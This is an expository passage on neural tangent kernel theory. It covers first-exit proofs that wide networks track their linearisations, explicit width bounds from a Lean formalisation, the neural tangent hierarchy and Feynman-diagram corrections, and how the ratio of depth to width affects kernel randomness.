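The estimates in the previous section either cover a single gradient step or take as given how far the weights move. Over a whole run, that distance has to be derived, and the derivation risks being circular. The kernel stays near its initial value if the weights move little, the weights move little if the training errors shrink quickly, and the errors shrink quickly if the kernel stays near its initial value. The standard proof for the square loss avoids this circularity by considering the first moment at which the weights could have moved too far.

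### The proof in six steps

The version here follows Lee and colleagues, rewritten for gradient flow and the NTK scaling. Let $J_t$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the gradients $\nabla f_t(x_i)$, so that $H_t=J_tJ_t^{\top}$, and let $R_0$ be an upper limit on the length of the initial residual. With high probability over the initial weights, some constant $B$ that does not depend on the width satisfies

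$$\|J(\theta)\|\le B,\qquad \|J(\theta)-J(\theta')\|\le\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

for all weights within a fixed distance of $\theta_0$. The second inequality is the Hessian bound of the previous section in another form, with its logarithms left out.

The argument starts with the random initial matrix $H_0$, which approaches $H^\infty$ as the width grows. A wide enough network therefore satisfies $\|H_0-H^\infty\|\le\lambda_0/3$ with high probability.

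Adding a matrix of norm $\varepsilon$ to a symmetric matrix changes each eigenvalue by at most $\varepsilon$, so the smallest eigenvalue of $H_0$ is at least $2\lambda_0/3$, which is positive. If training changes the kernel matrix by at most another $\lambda_0/3$, as we assume for now, then the smallest eigenvalue of every $H_t$ is at least $\lambda_0/3$.

Under that supposition the residual decays exponentially. Its equation $dr/dt=-H_tr$ gives

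$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2=-2\,r^{\top}H_t\,r\le-\frac{2\lambda_0}{3}\|r\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|r(t)\|\le R_0\,e^{-\lambda_0t/3}.$$

The weights move at speed $\|J_t^{\top}r(t)\|$, which is at most $B\|r(t)\|$. Adding up the speed over time gives the fourth step, a limit on the total movement:

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\int_0^tBR_0\,e^{-\lambda_0s/3}\,ds=\frac{3BR_0}{\lambda_0}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_0t/3}\right)<\frac{3BR_0}{\lambda_0}.$$

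Training can go on forever and the weights still cover only a finite distance, because they slow down as the errors disappear.

The fifth step turns movement back into a statement about the kernel. Since $H_t-H_0=J_tJ_t^{\top}-J_0J_0^{\top}$, its norm is at most $2B\,\|J_t-J_0\|$, and therefore

$$\|H_t-H_0\|\le 2B\cdot\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{3BR_0}{\lambda_0}=\frac{6B^3R_0}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}.$$

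This drift is below $\lambda_0/3$, as supposed, once $m>(18B^3R_0/\lambda_0^2)^2$. To remove that assumption, suppose the weights reach distance $3BR_0/\lambda_0$ from their start, and let $t_1$ be the first time they do. The drift bound depends only on the distance, so it holds until $t_1$. The eigenvalue bound and the decay of the residual follow. But by the movement bound, the weights are then strictly closer than $3BR_0/\lambda_0$ at time $t_1$, which is a contradiction. So the weights never reach that distance, and all the bounds hold for the whole run.

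It remains to compare outputs. Let $\Delta=r-r_{\mathrm{lin}}$ be the gap between the trained and the linearised network on the training inputs, $\varepsilon$ the largest kernel drift and $\mu$ the smallest eigenvalue of $H_0$. Subtracting the two residual equations gives $d\Delta/dt=-H_0\Delta-(H_t-H_0)(r_{\mathrm{lin}}+\Delta)$, and hence

$$\|\Delta(t)\|\le\varepsilon\int_0^te^{-\mu(t-s)}\left(R_0e^{-\mu s}+\|\Delta(s)\|\right)ds.$$

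The unknown $\Delta$ appears on both sides. Grönwall's inequality deals with this situation: a function that is at most $a(t)$ plus $\varepsilon$ times its own integral, with $a$ non-decreasing, is at most $a(t)e^{\varepsilon t}$. Applied to $e^{\mu t}\|\Delta(t)\|$, it yields

$$\|\Delta(t)\|\le\varepsilon R_0\,t\,e^{-(\mu-\varepsilon)t}\le\frac{\varepsilon R_0}{e\,(\mu-\varepsilon)}.$$

The finite-time theorem of the previous section also produced an exponential factor, which made its bound useless for long runs. Here the decay $e^{-\mu t}$ is faster than the growth $e^{\varepsilon t}$. With the drift bound substituted, the gap never exceeds about $6.6\,B^3R_0^2/(\lambda_0^2\sqrt m)$.

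On the training inputs the gap eventually returns to zero, since both networks end up fitting the labels. At a new input $x$ nothing forces them to agree. The gap there changes at the rate

$$-\bigl(k_t(x)-k_0(x)\bigr)\cdot r_{\mathrm{lin}}(t)-k_t(x)\cdot\Delta(t),$$

with $k_t(x)$ the vector of similarities $K_t(x,x_i)$. Both terms decay fast enough to have finite integrals, each of order $1/\sqrt m$. The two networks can therefore settle on different predictions, but the difference is still of order $1/\sqrt m$.

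### The uniform theorem and the role of λ0

Theorem 2.1 of Lee and colleagues states the result for fully connected networks of any fixed depth with all hidden layers of width $m$. It assumes the square loss, distinct training inputs, $\lambda_0>0$, and an activation function whose derivative is bounded and Lipschitz. Gradient descent must use a step size

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_0+\lambda_{\max}},$$

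where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$; gradient flow needs no such condition. Then for every input of length at most one, with probability arbitrarily close to one over the initial weights,

$$\sup_{t\ge0}|f_t(x)-f_{\mathrm{lin},t}(x)|,\quad \sup_{t\ge0}\frac{\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt m},\quad \sup_{t\ge0}\|H_t-H_0\|_F\;=\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The middle quantity again shows that the weight vector as a whole moves a distance of order one.

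The step-size condition ensures that one step of gradient descent multiplies every component of the residual by at most $1-\eta\lambda_0$ under the limiting kernel. In the two-point example it allows steps up to 2.00, while the linearised network on its own is stable for steps up to 2.16. The two limits are nearly equal when $\lambda_0$ is small compared with $\lambda_{\max}$, so the condition then rules out few stable step sizes.

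The theorem is asymptotic. Its constants depend on the number of examples, the depth and $\lambda_0$ in ways the proof leaves unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how wide a particular network has to be. The six steps do show how the required width depends on $\lambda_0$. A small $\lambda_0$ lengthens training, which gives the weights more time to move, and also reduces the drift the proof allows. Each effect contributes one factor of $1/\lambda_0$ to the required $\sqrt m$, so the required width grows as $1/\lambda_0^4$. Du and colleagues' 2018 theorem for ReLU networks has the same fourth power. In the two-point example, halving the angle between the inputs from 18 to 9 degrees lowers $\lambda_0$ from 0.072 to 0.031, which would raise a width requirement of this form about thirtyfold.

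A penalty on the distance from the initial weights can take over the role of $\lambda_0$. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, add $\tfrac12\beta\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the square loss. The residual then no longer goes to zero, so the third step fails as written. They follow the gradient of the penalised loss instead and show that it decays exponentially. The network's own curvature, of order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$, could slow this decay, but in a wide network the penalty's curvature $\beta$ outweighs it. The gap between the network and its linearisation stays of order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ for all time, and for $\beta>0$ the result holds even if $\lambda_0=0$. The penalty also changes where training ends: the linearised network converges to

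$$f_0(x)+k_0(x)^{\top}(H_0+\beta I)^{-1}(y-f_0),$$

where $f_0$ in the last bracket is the vector of initial outputs on the training inputs, and this function no longer fits the labels exactly. Without a penalty, Plenk and colleagues obtain the same rate for losses whose second derivative in the outputs is strictly positive definite, but cross-entropy needs a separate argument.

### A bound for short runs and a bound for all time

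Chizat and colleagues offer two results for the square loss that divide the problem differently. Their Theorem 2.3 does not involve the smallest eigenvalue at all. Let $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)$ be the Lipschitz constants of the model and of its derivative near the initial weights. Count training in steps of size $1/\mathrm{Lip}(h)^2$, roughly the largest stable step, so that $T$ steps correspond to time $T/\mathrm{Lip}(h)^2$. For a model with output scale one, the theorem then reads

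$$\frac{\|h(\theta_T)-h_{\mathrm{lin}}(\theta_{\mathrm{lin},T})\|}{\|h(\theta_0)-y\|}\;\le\;T^2\,\|h(\theta_0)-y\|\,\frac{\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)}{\mathrm{Lip}(h)^2},$$

as long as $T$ is small enough that the weights stay in the region where the Lipschitz constants apply. The right-hand side is $T^2$ times the criterion $\kappa$ of the previous section, with Lipschitz constants in place of derivatives at the starting point.

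The bound grows with the square of training time because its derivation integrates over time twice. The square loss never increases along gradient flow, so the weights have bounded speed and the kernel's change grows at most in proportion to time. The part of the dynamics that uses the initial kernel can only pull the network and its linearised model together. The kernel's change can push them apart at a rate at most proportional to time, so the distance between them grows at most as the square of time.

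The consequence for width is severe. Under the NTK scaling $\kappa$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$. With all other constants set to 1, keeping the gap below 10% of the initial residual requires

$$\frac{T^2}{\sqrt m}\le0.1,\qquad\text{that is}\qquad m\ge100\,T^4.$$

A run of 100 steps needs $10^{10}$ neurons, and a run of 10 steps needs a million. Real constants will differ from 1, but the number of neurons needed still grows as the fourth power of the number of steps.

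Theorem 2.4 removes the dependence on time but adds a conditioning assumption, that the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ of the initial gradient matrix $J_0$ is positive. The square of $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H_0$. The theorem covers every smooth, strongly convex loss, including the square loss. If the output scale $\alpha$ is large enough, the residual decays exponentially, and for a model that starts from zero output, the gap to the linearised model stays of order $1/\alpha$ for all time. The two models' weights also stay within order $\log\alpha/\alpha^2$ of each other, which extends the comparison to new inputs.

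For the square loss and zero initial output, the threshold on $\alpha$ is $32\,\|y\|\,\|J_0\|\,\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)/\sigma_{\min}^3$. In the notation of the six-step proof, with scale one and $\sigma_{\min}^2\approx\lambda_0$, it becomes

$$m>\frac{1024\,B^4\|y\|^2}{\lambda_0^3}.$$

This is one power of $\lambda_0$ better than the six-step proof. Chizat and colleagues only need $J_t$ to stay within $\sigma_{\min}/2$ of $J_0$, while a proof that works with the kernel matrix has to keep $J_tJ_t^{\top}$ within a fraction of $\lambda_0$ of its initial value.

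The uniform bound is about as large as the finite-time bound at the point when the slowest pattern in the labels starts to fit. This takes roughly $T=B^2/\lambda_0$ steps, and at that $T$ the right-hand side of Theorem 2.3 becomes $B^3R_0/(\lambda_0^2\sqrt m)$, which matches the relative gap from the Grönwall step up to a factor of about 7. Large datasets often have a tiny $\lambda_0$, and practitioners stop training long before $T$ reaches this value. For such runs Chizat and colleagues recommend the finite-time bound, even though it grows as $T^2$.

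### ReLU networks

All of these theorems assume a derivative that changes smoothly with the weights. The derivative of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, so the gradient matrix has no Lipschitz constant and the fifth step of the proof fails. In their 2018 analysis of two-layer ReLU networks, Du and colleagues replaced that step with a count of neurons.

Suppose the inputs have length one and no neuron's weight vector has moved farther than $\rho$. A neuron can have switched on or off at $x_i$ only if $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|\le\rho$. Since $w_r(0)\cdot x_i$ is a standard Gaussian variable, this holds for a fraction of at most about $0.8\rho$ of the neurons. Each entry of the kernel matrix depends on two inputs, so it changes by at most about $1.6\rho$, and the norm of the $n\times n$ matrix changes by at most about $1.6n\rho$.

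As before, $\rho$ is bounded because the residual decays. Each neuron's speed is at most $\sqrt n\,\|r\|/\sqrt m$, so $\rho$ is of order $\sqrt n\,R_0/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$. When $R_0$ is of order $\sqrt n$, the width must be of order $n^4/\lambda_0^4$ to keep the drift below a fraction of $\lambda_0$. Du and colleagues got $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ because they bounded the norm of the change by the sum of all $n^2$ entries.

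The ReLU's kinks do not worsen the rate in $m$. The ReLU is exactly linear on either side of its kink, so a neuron that has not switched at $x$ adds no linearisation error there. About $\sqrt m$ neurons may switch, each moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, and the output is scaled by $1/\sqrt m$. The total error is therefore at most of order $\sqrt m\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}=1/\sqrt m$, the same as for a smooth network.

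### Averaging over the initial draw

High-probability theorems exclude a small set of initial weights for which their bounds may fail, but a result about the distribution of trained networks has to include those weights. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) prove such a result for two-layer networks under the square loss in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*. At a fixed test input $x$, they compare the network's output $f_t(x)$, which is random because its initial weights are random, with the Gaussian variable $G_t(x)$ that describes an infinitely wide network at the same training time.

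Their measure is the quadratic Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W_2$: pair the draws of one variable with the draws of the other so that the root-mean-square difference is as small as possible, and take that difference. For input dimension $d$ and a fixed number $q\ge5$, and once the network is wide enough relative to $\lambda_0$,

$$\mathcal W_2^2\bigl(f_t(x),G_t(x)\bigr)\;\le\;q\left(\frac{a_1\log m}{\lambda_0^3\,m\,d}+\frac{a_2\,d}{\lambda_0^{\,q}\,m^{q/4}}\,(1+t^8)\right),$$

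where $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not depend on $m$, $d$ or $t$. At a fixed time the distance itself shrinks like $\sqrt{\log m/m}$, in line with the high-probability results. The term with $t^8$ comes entirely from the unlucky draws. For them no lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue is available, so nothing in the proof stops the estimate from growing during training.

Mosig García and colleagues say that a larger $q$ makes this term negligible for any training time that grows polynomially with the width. This is probably too generous, because their proof adds the distance between the network and its linearisation to the distance between the linearisation and $G_t(x)$. They bound the second distance at a test input by a term of order $(1+t^2)/m$, so the combined bound vanishes only if $t$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt m$. They do not know whether the power $t^8$ is sharp.

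The theorem requires a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU, though they conjecture that the result extends to it. To check the decay, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the measured distance fell roughly as a power of the width. Each network had a single training point, so the experiment does not test how the distance depends on $\lambda_0$ or on the amount of data.

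### Explicit widths from a machine-checked proof

Most of these results leave their constants unspecified. Zhu's Lean formalisation does not. Its main theorem covers two-layer networks in which both layers train, with fixed biases, symmetric initialisation and a bounded activation function with bounded, Lipschitz derivative. If $\lambda_0>0$ and the width meets explicit conditions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

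$$\|r(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2\,e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$$

at all times. Lean has checked the whole argument, including the case of tanh. The development runs to about 76,600 lines, partly because Zhu had to supply the matrix version of Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random matrices strays from its mean.

The circularity also affected Zhu's proof. The version first submitted for review assumed the limit on each neuron's movement, which Zhu has since derived by a first-exit argument like the one above. The theorem covers only the training residual. A separate Lean lemma bounds the linearisation error by a multiple of $1/\sqrt m$, but it still assumes that the residual decays, because the two results measure distances between weights differently.

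The one assumption about the data, $\lambda_0>0$, does not always hold. If every tanh neuron started with zero weights and zero bias, the limiting kernel would reduce to the inner products of the inputs, and its matrix would be singular whenever $n$ exceeds the input dimension. For Gaussian weights and random inputs on the unit sphere, Zhu estimated $\lambda_0$ numerically and put the estimates into the width conditions, with labels of typical size one and $\delta=0.01$. Because the estimates are numerical, Lean certifies the formulas but not the figures calculated from them.

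| Training points | Input dimension | Estimated $\lambda_0$ | Width for concentration | Width for kernel drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.048–0.066 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 0.054–0.086 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The first two steps of the proof require the concentration width, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel safely positive. The drift width keeps it that way during training. The network has to satisfy both conditions, so it needs more than $10^{15}$ neurons for sixteen data points.

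Following the drift condition through with $n=16$ and $\lambda_0=0.05$ shows where the number comes from. The proof allows each neuron to move by up to $12n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$, or $3{,}840/\sqrt m$. A kernel entry can change by 14 times that amount, and the norm of the matrix by another factor of $n$, which makes $860{,}160/\sqrt m$. The total has to stay below $\lambda_0/4=0.0125$. This requires $\sqrt m$ to exceed 69 million, and squaring gives $4.7\times10^{15}$. In general the condition is

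$$m>\left(\frac{672\,n^2}{\lambda_0^2}\right)^2.$$

The movement bound seems to be the main reason the required width is so large. It combines the largest gradient a residual of given length could produce with the slowest rate at which any residual could decay. These two worst cases occur at opposite ends of the spectrum, since errors along slowly decaying directions produce small gradients. In the linearised network, the weights end at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{y^{\top}H_0^{-1}y}$ from their start, which is at most about $\|y\|/\sqrt{\lambda_0}\approx18$ here. A typical neuron therefore moves by at most about $18/\sqrt m$, less than a two-hundredth of what the proof allows for. Replacing 3,840 with 18 and changing nothing else would reduce the required width to about $10^{11}$. This is not a proof, since a few neurons could move much farther than the typical one, but it indicates how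 much of the required width comes from the method.

Zhu found that a tighter variance limit in the concentration step greatly reduces the estimated width. Bernstein's inequality needs a limit on the variance of the random matrices, and the usual choice assumes that every neuron's contribution always has its greatest possible size, in the same direction. The row-covariance refinement, a classical idea, instead uses the average squared contribution in the worst direction. For 16 points, this lowers the variance limit from 1,024 to a median of about 20. The estimated width needed to hold the kernel within 0.3 of its mean falls from about 400,000 to 8,900 neurons for 16 points, and from 1.7 million to 16,800 for 32 points.

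However, a deviation of 0.3 is too coarse for the proof because it is several times larger than $\lambda_0$. At a deviation of $\lambda_0/2$, the refinement lowers the estimate for 16 points from 33–61 million neurons to 0.55–1.4 million. Zhu has not yet built the refinement into the main theorem. Doing so would not lower the overall requirement, because the refinement concerns only the randomness of the initial kernel and the figure of $10^{15}$ comes from the movement of the weights.

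### How far trained networks drift

Networks of ordinary width follow their linearisations far more closely than you would expect from these figures. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes, using full-batch gradient descent with a small step size. They compared it with the linearised network, whose path they computed from its exact solution. Individual outputs, individual weights and the training and test loss stayed close throughout. They saw similarly good agreement for a convolutional network with 512 channels trained on 128 images, and for a residual network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images using the square loss and stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

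None of this contradicts the theorems, which give sufficient rather than necessary widths. The experiments also go beyond the theorem of Lee and colleagues, which covers neither the ReLU nor stochastic gradients. The effect of training-set size agrees with the theory in direction. For sets of 32 to 4,096 examples, the final distance between a network and its linearisation grew with the size of the set and shrank with width. Agreement on 256 images at width 2,048 therefore does not guarantee agreement at the same width on a much larger set.

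The kernel also drifts less than the proof guarantees. In Lee and colleagues' MNIST experiment, described earlier, the drift shrank roughly like $1/m$, faster than the proven $1/\sqrt m$. The two-layer network suggests why. To first order, the change in the kernel is an average over $m$ neurons of terms proportional to each neuron's movement, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$. Each neuron's movement carries the random sign of its output weight $a_r$, so the terms largely cancel, and their average is smaller by another factor of $1/\sqrt m$. Expansions in powers of $1/m$ make this argument precise. The proof gives a weaker bound because it adds up absolute values, which cannot cancel.

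The Grönwall step works for any fixed kernel put in place of the moving one, and the resulting error in the outputs is proportional to the error in the kernel. A finite network's own linearisation therefore predicts its outputs better than the infinite-width kernel does, because using the infinite-width kernel adds the random deviation of $H_0$ from $H^\infty$ to the drift. At width 2,048, that deviation would be about 45 times the drift if the constants were equal. The theorems don't explain this difference, because they give both errors the same order, $1/\sqrt m$.

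In Lee and colleagues' wide networks, the drift during training causes less error than the initial randomness. In Zhu's conditions, however, controlling the drift takes about ten million times as many neurons as controlling the initial randomness. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in depth and activation function, but it suggests that most of the $10^{15}$ neurons are needed because the drift is hard to bound, not because it is large. Any guarantee on test error that relies on the same drift bound has the same problem.

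## The leading correction at finite width and the effect of depth

The theorems for smooth networks show that the kernel drifts by at most order $1/\sqrt m$, while Lee and colleagues measured a drift closer to $1/m$. Estimating the drift, rather than just bounding it, requires an equation for how the kernel changes during training.

### The neural tangent hierarchy

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, obtained such an equation by applying the chain rule again. They average the square loss over the $n$ examples, so the familiar residual equation gains a factor $1/n$:

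$$\frac{d}{dt}r_i(t)=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_t(x_i,x_j)\,r_j(t).$$

The kernel is itself a function of the weights, so the same calculation gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}K_t(x_i,x_j)=-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}K^{(3)}_t(x_i,x_j,x_k)\,r_k(t),\qquad K^{(3)}_t(x,x',x'')=\nabla K_t(x,x')\cdot\nabla f_t(x'').$$

$K^{(3)}$ measures how much a small weight change that moves the output at $x''$ also changes the similarity between $x$ and $x'$. It depends on the weights too, so its rate of change involves a fourth-order object $K^{(4)}$, and so on. This infinite system of equations, called the neural tangent hierarchy, is exact at every width if the activation function is smooth enough.

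The hierarchy is useful because its higher levels are small. In a two-layer network with fixed output weights $a_r=\pm1$,

$$K^{(3)}(x,x',x'')=\frac{x\cdot x'}{m^{3/2}}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x'')\Bigl[\sigma''(w_r\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x')\,(x\cdot x'')+\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,\sigma''(w_r\cdot x')\,(x'\cdot x'')\Bigr].$$

The random signs $a_r$ cancel most of this sum, as in the earlier estimate of the drift, so $K^{(3)}$ starts at order $1/m$. One more derivative brings another factor $a_r/\sqrt m$. Since $a_r^2=1$, the terms of $K^{(4)}$ no longer cancel, and its $m$ terms of order $1/m^2$ add up to order $1/m$. The terms of $K^{(5)}$ have random signs again, and their sum is of order $1/m^2$.

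Huang and Yau proved estimates of this kind for deep networks of fixed depth. The kernel changes at a rate of at most $(1+t)/m$, up to logarithms of $m$. The factor $1+t$ appears because $K^{(3)}$ starts at order $1/m$ and $K^{(4)}$ can increase it by about $1/m$ per unit of time. So over any fixed training time the drift is of order $1/m$, as Lee and colleagues had measured. The theorem excludes the ReLU and requires any small group of training inputs to be linearly independent by a fixed margin, which rules out near-duplicates.

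### What truncation assumes and how long it lasts

Each level of the hierarchy depends on the next, so the hierarchy can't be solved as it stands. Huang and Yau truncate it at level $p$ by freezing $K^{(p)}$ at its initial value. Truncation at $p=2$ freezes the kernel and recovers the linearised network. Truncation at $p=3$ lets the kernel change but freezes $K^{(3)}$, which drives that change. Truncation assumes that the first omitted level is too small to matter before training ends.

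For even $p$, their error bound for the vector of training outputs is, up to constants,

$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{p-1}\sqrt n}{m^{p/2}}\,\min\Bigl\{t,\frac n\lambda\Bigr\},\qquad\text{valid for}\quad t\lesssim\min\Bigl\{\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda m}{n}},\;m^{\frac{p}{2(p+1)}}\Bigr\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of $H_0$ and the time limit leaves out logarithms. Two further levels multiply the error by about $t^2/m$, so they help only while $t$ is well below $\sqrt m$. Fitting the training set takes a time of about $n/\lambda$, again up to a logarithm. The validity window covers the whole run once $m$ exceeds roughly $(n/\lambda)^3$, and at that width Huang and Yau also prove that the training error decays exponentially. Earlier theorems for deep networks needed a fourth power.

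With $p=2$, the bound applies to the linearisation gap itself. For an initial residual of order $\sqrt n$, the relative gap is at most about $t^3/m$, compared with the $T^2/\sqrt m$ of Chizat and colleagues. With all constants set to 1, keeping the relative gap below 10% at time 100 takes $10^7$ neurons instead of $10^{10}$, provided $\lambda/n$ is above about 0.001. Higher levels take much more computation, because $K^{(3)}$ has $n^3$ entries on the training set, or a billion for a thousand examples.

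### Counting powers of the width

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, reached the $1/m$ rate in the same month by a different method. Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to keep track of averages of products of Gaussian variables, lead here to a counting rule that can be used without drawing any diagrams.

Take an average, over random initial weights, of a product of $q$ factors, each of them the network's output or one of its derivatives. Link two factors if they share a derivative index that the expression sums over. If the links form $E$ clusters with an even number of factors and $O$ clusters with an odd number, the average is at most of order $m^s$ with

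$$s=E+\frac O2-\frac q2.$$

The tangent kernel is a product of two linked gradients, so $s=1+0-1=0$ and the kernel stays at order one. Its time derivative contains a second derivative linked to two gradients, multiplied by a separate factor $f$ from the residual. These form one cluster of three factors and one cluster of a single factor, so $s=0+1-2=-1$. Further time derivatives never raise the exponent. If the kernel also has a convergent Taylor series in time, and that series can be exchanged with the large-width limit, the average change in the kernel is of order $1/m$ at any fixed time. Dyer and Gur-Ari extend the argument to stochastic gradient descent.

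The rule is a conjecture in general, but they proved it for deep linear networks, for ReLU networks with all inputs equal, and for smooth networks with one hidden layer. In their tests on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, the fitted exponents for the average that drives the kernel were −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01 for linear, ReLU and tanh networks. For another average, the rule's upper bound was −1 but the linear and ReLU networks gave −2.01, so the bound is not always tight. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the diagrams to convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

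Since the fifth level contributes only at order $1/m^2$, keeping the third and fourth levels gives the leading correction explicitly:

$$K_t(x,x')\approx K_0(x,x')-\frac1n\int_0^t\sum_jK_0^{(3)}(x,x',x_j)\,r_j(s)\,ds+\frac1{n^2}\int_0^t\!\!\int_0^s\sum_{j,k}K_0^{(4)}(x,x',x_j,x_k)\,r_j(s)\,r_k(u)\,du\,ds,$$

where $r(s)=e^{-H_0s/n}r(0)$ is the linearised network's residual. Everything on the right is known before training starts.

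The formula also shows when the coefficient of $1/m$ is large. By the end of training, the first integral becomes $-\sum_jK_0^{(3)}(x,x',x_j)\,[H_0^{-1}r(0)]_j$, which divides each component of the initial residual by its eigenvalue. The second integral divides by products of two eigenvalues. With the eigenvalues of the two-point example, 0.928 and 0.072, a residual along the slow direction gets about 13 times the weight of one along the fast direction in the third-order term, and about 170 times in the fourth-order term. A network can therefore follow the $1/m$ law and still be far from its linearisation if the labels have large components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

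The average kernel at initialisation also has a correction of order $1/m$. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) derived it for fully connected networks in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. With the smooth activation GeLU, the corrected kernel matched averages over randomly drawn networks at widths above about 20. With ReLU, the average of $K_0(x,x)$ needs no correction at any width, but the average for two different inputs does. The kernel of a single randomly drawn network still differs from the average by order $1/\sqrt m$.

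### The ratio of depth to width

All these expansions hold the depth fixed and hide it in their constants. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, kept it explicit for fully connected ReLU networks with weight variance $2/m$. They proved that

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)]^2}\simeq e^{5L/m},$$

where $\simeq$ means up to constant factors that do not depend on depth or width. A ratio of 1 would mean a deterministic kernel.

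The number 5 comes from a single layer. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by an average of $m$ terms of the form $2\max(0,z)^2$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the layer's factor has mean 1 and second moment $1+5/m$. Over $L$ layers, the second moments multiply to give $(1+5/m)^L\approx e^{5L/m}$. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/m_l$ over all layers $l$ replaces $L/m$, so one layer of 10 neurons contributes as much randomness as 100 layers of 1,000 neurons each.

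In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) later computed the exact limit as depth and width grow together, which gives the missing constants. The fourth column below uses their formula for inputs whose dimension is much smaller than the width.

| Depth $L$ | Width $m$ | $L/m$ | Standard deviation of $K_0(x,x)$ relative to its mean | $(L^2/m)\,e^{5L/m}$ |
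|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 67% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 67% | 16 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 243% | 3,000 |

The two networks with a depth-to-width ratio of 0.1 have equally random kernels, although one is ten times as wide and has about a thousand times as many weights. At a width of 1,000, going from 10 layers to 100 more than triples the kernel's relative fluctuation. The kernel's standard deviation equals its mean at a ratio of about 0.19.

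The last column concerns movement. Hanin and Nica showed that one gradient step on a single example changes $K(x,x)$, on average and as a fraction of its mean, by about

$$\eta\,\frac{L^2}{m\,d}\,e^{5L/m},$$

up to constants, with $d$ the input dimension. At a fixed step size, then, the ratio does not determine the movement on its own: the deeper of the two networks with ratio 0.1 moves ten times as much. But the kernel itself grows in proportion to $L$, so a stable step size has to shrink like $1/L$. With that adjustment the relative change per step again depends on depth and width only through $L/m$.

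Hanin and Nica infer that deep, wide networks may learn features from data even in the lazy setting. Their theorem is limited evidence for this, because it shows that the kernel moves but not that it moves in a useful direction. Flipping the signs of all the output weights reverses both $f$ and $K^{(3)}$, so the label's contribution to the kernel's first change averages to zero over random initialisations, and the remaining average comes from the network's own random output. Earlier work by Hanin and others had found training numerically unstable unless $L/m$ is fairly small. Hanin and Nica therefore conjecture a regime of "weak feature learning", in which $L/m$ is small enough for stable training but large enough for the kernel to adapt.

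### The variance of the initial weights

Hanin and Nica's result applies to weights drawn with variance $2/m$. Seleznova and Kutyniok use variance $\sigma_w^2/m$ and let $\sigma_w^2$ vary. For the ReLU, gradients shrink as they travel back through the layers when $\sigma_w^2<2$ (the ordered phase) and grow when $\sigma_w^2>2$ (the chaotic phase). The boundary $\sigma_w^2=2$ is called critical, or the edge of chaos.

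When depth $L$ and width $m$ grow at a fixed ratio, the kernel's relative fluctuation is exponential in $L/m$ in the chaotic phase and at the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases, but vanishes in the ordered phase. The average change in the kernel during the first gradient step, as a fraction of the kernel, tends to infinity in the chaotic phase and to zero in the ordered phase. Multiplying the output by a large constant, as Chizat and colleagues do, makes a chaotic network lazy only if the constant grows exponentially with depth, and it leaves the initial kernel just as random.

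In the ordered phase, the kernel is stable because it is effectively the kernel of a shallow network, but the early layers barely train. With $\sigma_w^2=1$, each layer's bias terms contribute half as much to the average kernel as the next layer's, and the contribution of the weights decays exponentially with depth. The last ten layers therefore supply 99.9% of the bias part.

Guillen and colleagues proved that if the infinitely wide network is critical, the kernel's statistics remain critical at finite width, to every order in $1/m$. In ReLU networks of width 200, the average kernel grew linearly over 30 layers at $\sigma_w^2=2$ and exponentially above that value.

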